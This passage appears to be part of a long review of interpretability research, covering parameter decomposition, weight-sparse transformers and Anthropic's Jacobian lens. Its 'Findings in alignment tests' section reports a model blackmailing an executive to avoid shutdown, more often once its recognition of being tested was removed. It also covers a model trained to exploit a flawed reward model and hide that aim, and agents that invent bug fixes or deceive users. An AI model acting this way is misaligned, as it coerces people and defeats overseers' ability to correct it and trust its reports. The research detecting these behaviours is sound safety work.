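Turner and colleagues conclude that identifying interference weights is necessary but not sufficient for reading global circuits. They doubt that a more accurate score would help much, because these units have too many useful weights to read, even with the useless ones removed.

The number of useful weights depends on the choice of units. Suppose 1,000 tokens can end a word, another 1,000 can begin one, and every ending makes every beginning equally more likely. Describing this token by token takes a million weights, one for each pair. All of them help, so no pruning method should remove them. With one unit for "end of a word" and another for "start of a word", the same computation takes 1,000 weights into the first unit, one between the two, and 1,000 out of the second, which is about 500 times fewer. Turner and colleagues suspect that grouping tokens by language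 or part of speech would simplify their model in this way.

Part of the difficulty may also come from their particular model and transcoder. They report that several transcoder features are polysemantic and that the four attention heads probably are too. The model's loss was still falling when training stopped. But the interference between "IN" and "utions" does not depend on the transcoder, because both ends of the connection are tokens.

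It is unclear how the numbers would change in a large model. The CLT for Haiku has 30 million features, which form hundreds of trillions of possible pairs, too many to measure effectiveness or helpfulness for each one. Scores that take less compute, like ERA and TWERA, will still be necessary, and Turner and colleagues found that effectiveness gives results quite similar to a version of expected attribution. Deeper models also have longer chains of connections, which can't be studied in a one-layer model.

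Other researchers read weights using different units or in different kinds of model. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses the model's own attention heads and neurons as its units, which avoids the reconstruction error of a learned dictionary. It maps every channel the weights permit, independently of any input, so further evidence is needed to tell which ones the model uses on real text. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) reads connections between visual concepts directly from the weights of CLTs trained on image models.

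Another option is to make the connections sparse from the start. *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* (2025) describes a CLT that learns during training which virtual weights to keep, so that each feature depends on only a limited number of earlier ones. On a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, the features and their connections often made sense, but many features were never active and the reconstruction was poor. The choice of units was also a problem here, because a later feature that responds to animals may need separate connections from "elephant", "lizard", "cat" and hundreds of others if the dictionary has no earlier feature for "animal".

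## Decomposing the weights and training sparse models

A virtual weight connects two features from a separately trained dictionary, so any flaw in the dictionary also affects the virtual weights. Two other approaches don't use such a dictionary. Parameter decomposition splits an existing model's weights into simpler parts. Weight-sparse training produces a new model in which almost every weight is zero, which leaves far fewer connections to explain.

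### Three aims for the parts

You can write all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers. Parameter decomposition looks for other lists of the same length, called components, that add up to it. There are endless ways to split a list like this, so *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, sets three aims:

- The components should sum to the original weights.
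- The network should need as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Each component should be simple, which means that it involves few layers and that its matrices have low rank. A matrix of rank one reads a single direction in its input and writes a single direction to its output.

The first aim keeps the explanation within the original network, because any combination of components is a possible setting of the model's own weights. A transcoder is a different kind of network from the layer it replaces, so it may be able to compute things that the layer can't.

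Attribution-based decomposition used gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to an output. It then kept the k components with the largest estimates and trained them to reproduce the output by themselves. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes three problems with this method: every component takes up as much memory as the whole network, the user has to guess k in advance, and gradients often give poor estimates of the effect of removing a component.

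### Stochastic parameter decomposition

Their own method replaces the gradients with random ablations:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ. Given activations a, piece c calculates v_c · a and writes that multiple of u_c. These pieces are called subcomponents, because a full component may consist of several. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.
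2. Train small networks to predict the causal importance g_c(x) of each subcomponent on input x. A value of 1 means that the model needs the subcomponent on this input, and 0 means that it doesn't.
3. Draw a random number r_c between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent, and multiply the subcomponent by m_c = g_c(x) + (1 − g_c(x)) r_c.
4. Run the model with these altered weights and compare its output with the original output.
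5. Adjust the subcomponents and the predictions to reduce three things: the gap between W and the sum of the subcomponents, the change in the output, and the total importance Σ |g_c(x)|ᵖ, where the researchers choose the power p.

A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. Predicting an importance of 1 for every subcomponent would keep the output intact but maximize the penalty on total importance, so the method lowers each importance until the ablations start to damage the output.

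The ablations are random because removing all the seemingly unimportant subcomponents together can hide the effects of some that matter. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so both would seem unimportant. Random ablation sometimes removes only one of them, which changes the logit by 3, so both count as important.

### From tests on single inputs to a global set

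The importances are local because the method predicts them separately for each input. The random ablations connect them to the subcomponents, which are global because the same ones must work for every input in the training data and add up to the model's weights.

A layer with a single weight that doubles its input should decompose into one component with a weight of 2, which the layer needs on every input. A bad decomposition could have component A for the input 1 and component B for the input 2, each with a weight of 2, and a third component with a weight of −2 that no input needs. These three also sum to 2, and A alone gives the right output for the input 1. But if a random ablation keeps A, halves B and removes the third component, the layer multiplies that input by 3 instead of 2. Training therefore penalises this decomposition, although it needs only one component per input.

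Without such a penalty, a decomposition could have a separate component for every input in the training data, like a lookup table. It would reproduce all the outputs without showing how the model computes them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* argues that the stricter test also makes it possible to combine local explanations. If S₁ contains the subcomponents needed on one input and S₂ those needed on another, then running S₁ and S₂ together should still give the right output on both, because the extra subcomponents don't change the output on either input. In the bad decomposition, by contrast, running A and B together would multiply every input by 4.

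This might solve the problem of combining attribution graphs. You could merge the explanations of single prompts into one for a task, and keep merging until you had covered the whole model. However, this depends on the decomposition passing the test for the combinations people use, and training can only try a sample of them.

### Results on toy models

Bushnaq and colleagues first tested their method on the toy model that stores five features in two dimensions. Each feature has its own column in the weight matrix, and the model uses a column only when its feature is present. The method had 20 subcomponents available but used only five, one for each column. These five matched the columns almost perfectly in direction and to within about 1% in length. The attribution-based method had made them about 10% too short.

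They then inserted a layer into the model that passes its two-dimensional input on unchanged. A transcoder with a large dictionary could split this layer into more and more specialised features. The new method split it into two subcomponents, the minimum for a two-dimensional map, and still found one subcomponent for each of the five columns. The attribution-based method failed on this model.

A harder case was a network that uses 50 neurons to approximate 100 functions, so that each function is spread over several neurons. The method split the weights going into the neurons into 100 subcomponents, one per function. It treated the weights coming out of them as a single block, whereas the attribution-based method had split them into 100 parts. Bushnaq and colleagues think the earlier result came from a bad choice of k, but they had been unsure what the right decomposition was, even in this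 toy model.

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) decomposes gradients instead of weights. The method compares the model's output on one input with its output on another, chosen at random. The gradient of the difference with respect to the weights shows which weight changes would move the first output towards the second. The method then learns a fixed set of low-rank directions and approximately reconstructs each gradient from a few of them.

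In the model with five features, the method produced one direction per feature, with a reconstruction error of 19%. Moving the weights along one direction mainly affected inputs that contained its feature. But a gradient describes only small changes to the weights, and the directions need not add up to the model's weights. The method is therefore better suited to finding which weights an output is sensitive to than to giving a complete account of the model. Chrisman and colleagues also tried it on a real transformer and an image network, and describe those results as preliminary.

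### VPD on a small language model

Bushnaq, Braun, Sharkey and five others, mostly at Goodfire and the research programme MATS, extended stochastic decomposition to a complete language model in April 2026. Their new version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), tries random ablations and also searches for the most damaging ones by repeatedly adjusting the strengths of the unimportant subcomponents to make the output worse. It also penalises subcomponents that are important on many inputs, because a single rank-one subcomponent can otherwise combine two unrelated mechanisms.

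The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and the researchers trained it on a varied collection of text called the Pile. They decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices, but not the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use, and on average 205 of them mattered at each token. To measure what the decomposition loses, they found the point in the original model's training at which it had the same loss:

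| Subcomponents used | Loss | Share of the original training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones ablated by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The last figure is close to the one-tenth that Bushnaq gave for the best SAE at a single layer of GPT-4, although VPD covers every layer. The comparison is rough because the models are very different. Removing the unimportant subcomponents completely does more damage than removing them partially, which suggests that many of them still contribute a little.

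VPD seems to avoid the splitting that larger feature dictionaries cause. The number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (using a different cut-off from the 10,000 above) even when up to eight times as many were available. With transcoders, the number of features in use grew almost in line with dictionary size. VPD also reproduced the model more accurately than transcoders for a given number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers trained the methods on matching objectives.

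The decomposition also covers attention, which transcoders leave out. In the second layer, VPD found one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent that are important on nearly every token and together produce attention to the previous token across several heads. Researchers would normally call one of these a previous token head because it attends mostly to the previous token, but a single head is the wrong unit for describing behaviour that several heads produce together. Ablating the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating any other query subcomponent had little effect.

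### Short explanations that leave out most of the computation

The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". In one of two searches for the subcomponents behind this prediction, the researchers switched off every subcomponent the prediction didn't need. Six were enough, and the probability rose to 0.895. One path carried information about gender from "princess", and another responded to the verb "lost".

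This explanation is readable but incomplete. The six subcomponents promote "her" but do not suppress the many other parts of the model that promote different words. When an adversary could choose which of the other subcomponents to leave on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A search that included adversarial ablations kept 150 subcomponents, and the probability under attack was 0.443. Of these subcomponents, 95 also appeared at the same positions in the graph for "The prince lost his crown".

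This is a concern for circuit research in general, since most methods for finding task circuits check only what happens when everything else is turned off. A stricter test also has drawbacks. The researchers didn't try to explain all 150 subcomponents, and the edges in their graphs are still gradients, which hold only for one prompt.

VPD itself does not fully pass the adversarial test. After 20 steps of searching for damaging ablations, the model's output differed from the original by 0.83 nats. After 320 steps, the difference was 40 nats, which ruined the output. Some sets of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore matter a great deal, and it is unclear whether explanations of single prompts can be safely combined. But perfect robustness may be the wrong goal, because an adversary can add up interference from parts of the model that are otherwise inactive. *Interpreting Language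 Model Parameters* suggests requiring robustness only to ablations that someone might realistically want to make. A direct test would be to merge the subcomponents needed for several tasks and check that the result can still do each one.

The subcomponents also don't explain which of them matter on a new input. To find out, you have to run the network that predicts their importance. Going by its published dimensions, that network has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model, and nobody has explained how it works.

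If the subcomponents are real parts of the model, editing one should have a predictable effect. The researchers chose one that is active at the start of emoticons and changed the direction it writes, so that the model would complete them all as surprised faces. This worked, but had some side effects on other text. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects, while fine-tuning on ten examples caused more side effects across the whole dataset. The researchers say they picked an easy case. In *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a small hackathon project on the same model, fine-tuning one subcomponent labelled as specific to German worked better than fine-tuning a broader selection.

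### Training with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained sparse models instead of decomposing the weights of existing ones. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share of weights they kept fell from 100% to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models over the first half of training. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero. Each neuron has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread one concept over many neurons.

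They then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it, as others have done in ordinary models, but with nodes much smaller than attention heads. Each node was a single neuron or a single channel (one number in the residual stream or in an attention head's queries, keys or values). They fixed every node outside the circuit at its average value over the training text. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one without forced zeros) that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit's nodes from the sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task.

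The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first layer is active on both kinds of opening quotation mark. Another neuron's activation is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

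Leo Gao (2025), summarising the work, calls the circuits "global rather than datapoint dependent", but each one covers only the prompts of its task, as the IOI circuit does. Only some of the nodes had the same meaning throughout the training text. The quotation circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections between its four main parts and the rest of the model, and someone could plausibly work through all 41. In a circuit that counts nested brackets, six channels have 283 connections, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without knowing the task.

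The bracket circuit led to a successful prediction. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so the signal should weaken as a list gets longer. As predicted, the complete model failed to close long nested lists correctly, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than the circuit's accuracy on its own task, because Gao and colleagues had not used these prompts to find the circuit.

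### The cost of sparsity

For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. However, Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same ability, partly because today's chips are built to multiply full matrices and gain little from scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match the best dense ones. They hope to reach the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and to look for the same mechanisms in larger models.

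### Drori's replication

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiments with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked interpretable. Drori then found four signs that they did not show what the model was doing:

- **A nonsense task.** Pruning found a circuit that continued "when leo went to the woods," with "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. It needed only about 30 nodes for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for predicting "he" or "she".
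- **Missing attention.** In the original model, one head attended strongly to the name. In the pruned circuit it attended equally to every token, and the circuit worked only because the remaining nodes were almost inactive on everything except names.
- **Changed roles.** One node was active on male names in the original model and on female names in the circuit.
- **Wrong generalisation.** In prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the model should say "him". Drori pruned it on prompts where the two people had different genders. Many of the circuits simply chose the opposite of the second person's gender, so they failed when both had the same one. The original model was right on 81% of those prompts.

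The last result is the most serious for global explanation, because the circuit matches the model on the prompts used for pruning but not on slightly different ones. Drori repeated the pruning 100 times with different random starting points, and the circuits from the successful runs behaved very differently on the new prompts.

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed but does not fault sparse training. One important difference from the original study is that Drori set the removed nodes to zero, because this gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues used averages. Drori later suspected that averages would have been more faithful, although the circuit for choosing a pronoun would then have had about 100 nodes. One commenter on the post was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits, having usually found the opposite. Another, who works on parameter decomposition, reported similar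 problems and recommended letting an adversary choose which of the removed nodes to restore, which is the test that the six-part explanation of "her" failed.

### Explaining one weight at a time

Drori's criticism applies to circuits found by pruning for a task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study when a single weight matters across the whole training distribution, so they don't have to choose a task. They remove one MLP weight, find the tokens where the predictions change most, and have a language model write a rule for recognising such tokens. They then test the rule on new text by restoring the weight only where the rule applies and, in a separate test, only where it doesn't.

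Suppose the model's loss is 2.00 normally and 2.10 without the weight. If restoring the weight only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.02, the rule accounts for 80% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss to 2.09, 10% of the effect lies outside the rule. A rule passes if it accounts for at least 75% of the effect and at most 25% lies outside it. It also must not apply to more than half of all tokens, since a rule that covered every token would score perfectly.

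| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects had a reliable rule. This is fairly direct evidence that sparse training makes weights easier to explain globally, and it doesn't depend on the pruning method. But even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights have no such rule. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested the rules on the same kind of text they used to write them.

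### Existing models and new ones

Parameter decomposition explains an existing model, while weight-sparse training produces a new and weaker one. Explanations of the sparse model are useful for understanding other models only if those models work in similar ways. The shared failure on long lists suggests that they sometimes do.

Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" at every layer that translate the activations of one into those of the other. They changed the channel in the sparse model that records the type of quotation mark, then carried the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect.

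Sparsely connected cross-layer transcoders, which keep only some of the virtual weights between features, are a compromise. They take much less compute to train than a sparse language model, but they explain a substitute for the original model, with some reconstruction error. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* claims that the advantage of sparse weights is that we can be certain the interactions are sparse, with no interference weights to filter out.

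| Approach | What it explains | Largest model described |
|---|---|---|
| VPD | An existing model's own weights | 67 million parameters |
| Weight-sparse training | A new, less capable model | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |
| Sparsely connected transcoders | A substitute for an existing model's MLP layers | 70 million parameters |

These models are over 100 times smaller than the 8-billion-parameter ones in which researchers routinely trace circuits. The announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes parameter decomposition as more or less ready for models that people care about, but the paper lists larger models as future work. Both teams suggest reducing compute by covering less text. Researchers could use VPD to decompose a model on only one kind of data, or train a bridged sparse model on only a narrow set of tasks, such as refusing requests. Either approach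 would make larger models feasible sooner, but the explanation would cover only the prompts of a task instead of all inputs.

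## Average linear maps and the Jacobian lens

To explain a prediction with subcomponents, you have to know which of them matter on that input. A linear map is much easier to describe because it multiplies every input by the same matrix. No single matrix can reproduce a language model on all prompts, but researchers can calculate a new matrix for each prompt, or average over many prompts to get one matrix for all of them. The detached Jacobian is almost exact but only for the prompt it was calculated on, while the Jacobian lens uses an average, which is less accurate but applies to any prompt.

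### An exact linear map for one prompt

Because a Jacobian describes only small changes, multiplying it by the input usually doesn't give the output. Take Swish, an activation function that some language models use instead of ReLU:

Swish(x) = x · sigmoid(x)

At x = 2, the sigmoid is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The derivative is 1.09, and 1.09 × 2 is 2.18, which is too high. But if you treat the sigmoid as a constant when you take the derivative, you get 0.88, and 0.88 × 2 gives exactly 1.76.

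Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, does this for a whole language model. The method freezes the nonlinear factor of each activation function, the attention patterns, and the numbers that normalisation divides by, all at their values on one prompt. (Attribution graphs also freeze attention and normalisation.) The models have no added constants in their linear layers, so what remains is a linear map:

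y = Σᵢ Jᵢ⁺ xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the vector for token i of the prompt, y is the vector from which the model predicts the next token, and Jᵢ⁺ is the detached Jacobian for that token. Golden tested this on several families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. On the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the typical error was about a millionth of the typical size of the output, and about a thousandth at lower numerical precision.

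Golden then used singular value decomposition to split each matrix into pairs of input and output directions, ranked by strength. A few pairs accounted for nearly everything the matrix did. The strongest output directions corresponded to possible next words, such as "one" and "most", the word with which Llama 3.2 3B continues the prompt. The input directions corresponded to words from the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", but also to words with no clear connection to the prompt.

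The near-perfect reconstruction doesn't show that the detached Jacobian describes the computation, because many different matrices turn a given input vector into the same output vector. It also fails on other inputs, even close ones. In the Swish example, the map frozen at x = 2 gives 2.64 at x = 3, where the true value is 2.86. Its slope is 0.88, while the true slope at x = 2 is 1.09, so unlike an ordinary gradient, it gets the effect of small changes wrong. Golden has to calculate new matrices for every prompt.

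### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The logit lens is an older way to read a model's intermediate activations. It multiplies the residual stream at some layer by the unembedding matrix W_U, which the model uses to produce logits, as if that layer were the last. This gives a ranked list of words for each layer. The list is often informative in late layers, but earlier layers can represent the same information in different directions, which makes the list unintelligible.

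Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which Anthropic released in July 2026. For each layer ℓ, they calculate one matrix:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t, and t′ is the same position or a later one. E is an average over all such positions in 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, taken from text like the model's training data. To read an activation, they calculate

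lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

where norm rescales the vector and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The matrix J_ℓ stands in for all the layers after ℓ. Replacing it with the identity matrix, which changes nothing, gives the logit lens.

Gurnee and colleagues average Jacobians across prompts because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with how it uses the concept in that context. For example, to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to get from spiders to the number 8, so a Jacobian for this prompt alone would connect the spider activation to "8". In most other text, the same activation should make the model more likely to say "spider", so the average brings out "spider".

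Averaging can also hide an activation's effect on a word. Suppose a word's logit depends on two activations through the extended XOR function, x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. Its derivative with respect to x₁ is 1 − 2x₂, which is +1 in contexts where x₂ is 0 and −1 in contexts where x₂ is 1. If the two are equally common, the average is 0, and the lens shows no connection between x₁ and the word, although x₁ strongly affects the logit in every context. A word's absence from the readout is therefore not evidence that the activation has no effect on it.

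The J-lens matrix is the same for every prompt, but it is global only in that it describes average behaviour over a body of text. The amount of text seems to matter little, since a lens averaged over 10 passages already did better than the logit lens. Each readout is still local, because it describes one position in one prompt.

Gurnee and colleagues compared three lenses on six sets of prompts for which they knew an intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens ranked these concepts higher than the other two lenses did on all six sets. The tuned lens, which learns a matrix and a constant for each layer to predict the model's final output, tended to show the answer instead of the intermediate concept. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which it is not designed to do.

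*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, includes a small example on Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer open model. On a prompt about the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the logit lens only after layer 26. The J-lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first in layers 22 to 24.

### The global workspace and the J-space

In "global workspace", a term from brain science, "global" means available throughout the system, rather than valid for all inputs as in "global interpretability". In global workspace theory, many specialised processes in the brain work separately, and a piece of information becomes consciously accessible when a shared workspace makes it available to all of them. A model could have such a workspace even if nobody can explain the model's behaviour across all inputs.

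Gurnee and colleagues argue that language models have something with a similar function, but take no position on whether models have experiences. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary that Anthropic invited, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) examine the comparison with the brain. According to *J-Space*, they find strong evidence that the information is widely available within the model, but list major differences from a brain, such as the lack of a body and of recurrent activity.

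At each layer, the lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction, called a J-lens vector. There are more of these vectors than the residual stream has dimensions, so combining enough of them could produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that a few J-lens vectors can produce when added in positive amounts. They usually allow up to 25, since about that many are meaningfully active at once in the middle layers. Despite its name, the J-space isn't a separate region of the network or a fixed set of dimensions.

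The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations, beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. Most of what the model represents, including much of the grammar and low-level bookkeeping, is therefore outside it.

The readout also needs to be interpreted with care, because a word in it may just be part of how the model represents a broader category. When the model read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them were in the readout after it had read only the first few. When the words were unrelated, the readout contained only about six of the words already read at a time.

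### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether these concepts affect the output, Gurnee and colleagues measure how much of an activation lies along each of two J-lens vectors, swap the two amounts, and leave the rest unchanged. They usually do this at every token position across a band of layers. On the prompt about the animal that spins webs, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 8 to 6.

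They repeated this on 50 two-step factual prompts, each time replacing the intermediate concept with a random one from the same category. The answer that fit the new concept became the most likely one in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has the answer. This addresses the possible objection that the vector for "spider" already contains some of the answer "8".

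The next experiment tests the same swap in different contexts, so it bears more directly on global interpretability. If a vector means "France" wherever it appears, replacing it with the vector for "China" should change the answer to a question about France's capital, language or continent. This worked for France and China, but across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the right new answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and badly for number words. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the readout. The vectors therefore have some meaning that carries over between contexts, but a given vector may not work in a new one.

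The J-lens selects directions for their effect on words, so it is not surprising that changing them changes what the model says. In the essay *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, Erik Hoel objects that a workspace theory based only on reportability would be scientifically trivial. A better test is whether the J-space matters more than other representations of the same concept. Gurnee and colleagues found a direction for each concept without using the J-lens, by averaging activations, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. They then swapped each part separately:

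| What they swapped | New concept among the top five answers when the model names what it is thinking of | New answer ranked first on two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part of the concept directions inside the J-space made up only 6 to 7% of their variance in the naming task and 10 to 15% in the two-step questions, but it had most of the effect on the answer. When the remainder did change the answer, it mostly did so by changing the J-space in later layers.

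### Tasks that don't need the J-space

For some tasks, the model uses the same information without going through the J-space. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage that never named its language. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space made the model name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Results were similar on all eight passages tested. "Spanish" appeared in the readout for both tasks, so its presence alone didn't show whether the model was using it for a given task.

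Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space more broadly. At each position, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors, except those for words the model was about to output. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. The model still answered multiple-choice questions, judged sentiment and found answers in a text almost as well as before, but its translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of an unaltered Haiku 4.5. Its performance on maths problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results from the text.

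All of this applies only to part of the network. If you number the layers from 0 to 100, the J-space has workspace-like content from about layer 38 to layer 92. Readouts from earlier layers are mostly noise, and those from later layers show the next token. One test of the lower boundary, which didn't rely on the lens, replaced the name of a country with a mixture of two countries' vectors. In early layers, the activation reflected the proportions of the mixture, but from around layer 38 it switched sharply to one country or the other.

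### Findings in alignment tests

The lens can show concepts that a model doesn't mention. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the readout included "leverage", "threat" and "survival", as well as "fake" and "fictional". The last two words suggest that the model had recognised the situation as a test.

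Gurnee and colleagues then removed the vectors for these words. The share of responses stating that the model was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. This suggests that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised the test, though it still refused in most cases. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Neel Nanda points out a simpler explanation for part of the effect. Removing the vectors may just stop the model from writing words like "test", and what it writes affects what it does next.

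They also examined a model that other researchers had trained to get high scores from a flawed reward model (the system that scores answers during training) and to hide this aim. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its J-lens readouts even on unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a comparison model's readouts, or when they used the logit lens. Nanda found this result impressive, but warned that such training may make a model represent the subject it was trained on all the time, so a hidden aim that arose naturally could be harder to find.

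These clues are useful to someone investigating a model. But Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the J-space is enough, because a model might carry out a well-practised bad behaviour without using the J-space, as it does when continuing a Spanish passage.

### Counterfactual reflection training

If a model's silent reasoning uses representations of things it could say, then changing what it would say if someone asked should also change what it does when nobody asks. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction with counterfactual reflection training:

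1. They took 10,000 tasks, had Haiku 4.5 start on them, and stopped each attempt at a random turn.
2. They added a question asking the model to reflect, such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. The model wrote an answer with the help of principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave.
4. They removed the principles and trained the model to give the same answer without them. The training covered only the reflections, not the work on the task.

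They then tested the model without asking it to reflect. In 27 long transcripts, an agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one, and the model had to summarise the agent's progress. The model's average dishonesty score, from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In 100 role-plays with hidden instructions to deceive the user, its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

After training, words like "ethical" and "honestly" became more common in the readouts. Removing 176 such vectors brought the trained model's dishonesty score back up to 0.22 but hardly changed the original model's. In the role-plays, removing 63 vectors raised the trained model's score only to 0.23 and raised the original model's from 0.38 to 0.48. The J-space therefore seems to explain nearly all of the improvement in the first test but only part of it in the second. Nanda liked the technique but didn't consider it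 strong evidence for the workspace, because other theories of how models work could also have suggested it.

### Limits of the lens

The J-lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, which is its most obvious limit. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to combine them. Other concepts may have no suitable token. Gurnee and colleagues have a way to make vectors for longer phrases, but expect that others can improve it.

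The readout is also just a list of words. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" may all be present, but the list doesn't show how the model relates them. Some readouts make no sense, and the researchers don't know how often this happens. They also don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space, or how to predict which tasks need it. The lens therefore identifies some intermediate results in a computation but not the rules that produce them, which a global explanation would have to include.

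Gurnee and colleagues also left open whether the early layers contain nothing for the lens to read or whether the lens fails there. An average Jacobian that starts at an earlier layer has to approximate more layers, so its errors could build up.

### The outside review and replications

Nanda, who reviewed the work at Anthropic's request, accepts that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives useful access to it. He is less sure about the detailed properties of this memory and does not judge whether it resembles the workspace in the brain. He expects the lens to miss important things and produce many false positives, so it would be better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

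With two junior researchers, Nanda also tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using a lens averaged over only 25 passages. The results were mixed:

- The lens found intermediate concepts in prompts in other languages and in prompts with spelling mistakes.
- Swapping concepts had a weak effect on what the model reported.
- The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the setup or because the model was less capable.
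- On two-step factual questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept.

The last result leaves open a simpler explanation. If the vectors for "France" and "Paris" are similar, swapping "France" may work only because it partly swaps "Paris" too. Nanda thinks the results on Qwen don't separate the two explanations because the questions were too easy, but that the evidence from Claude does.

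The replication also found something new in the readout on ambiguous sentences, such as puns: Chinese phrases meaning "what does it mean", which are single tokens in Qwen's vocabulary. Steering the model away from these tokens made it less likely to detect the pun. This preliminary result suggests that the lens can sometimes show what the model is about to compute, as well as the results.

*J-Lens*, a post about a failed replication, reports that the logit lens beat the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. But its main score measured how well each lens recovered the model's next token, and Gurnee and colleagues had already found that the J-lens is worst at that. The J-lens also did worse at predicting the next few tokens of the text, and this result is harder to dismiss. Neither score tests whether a lens finds unspoken intermediate concepts, and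 the logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2. The post gives reason to doubt that the J-lens helps on small, old models, but it doesn't refute the results on larger ones.

### The R-lens and the J++ lens

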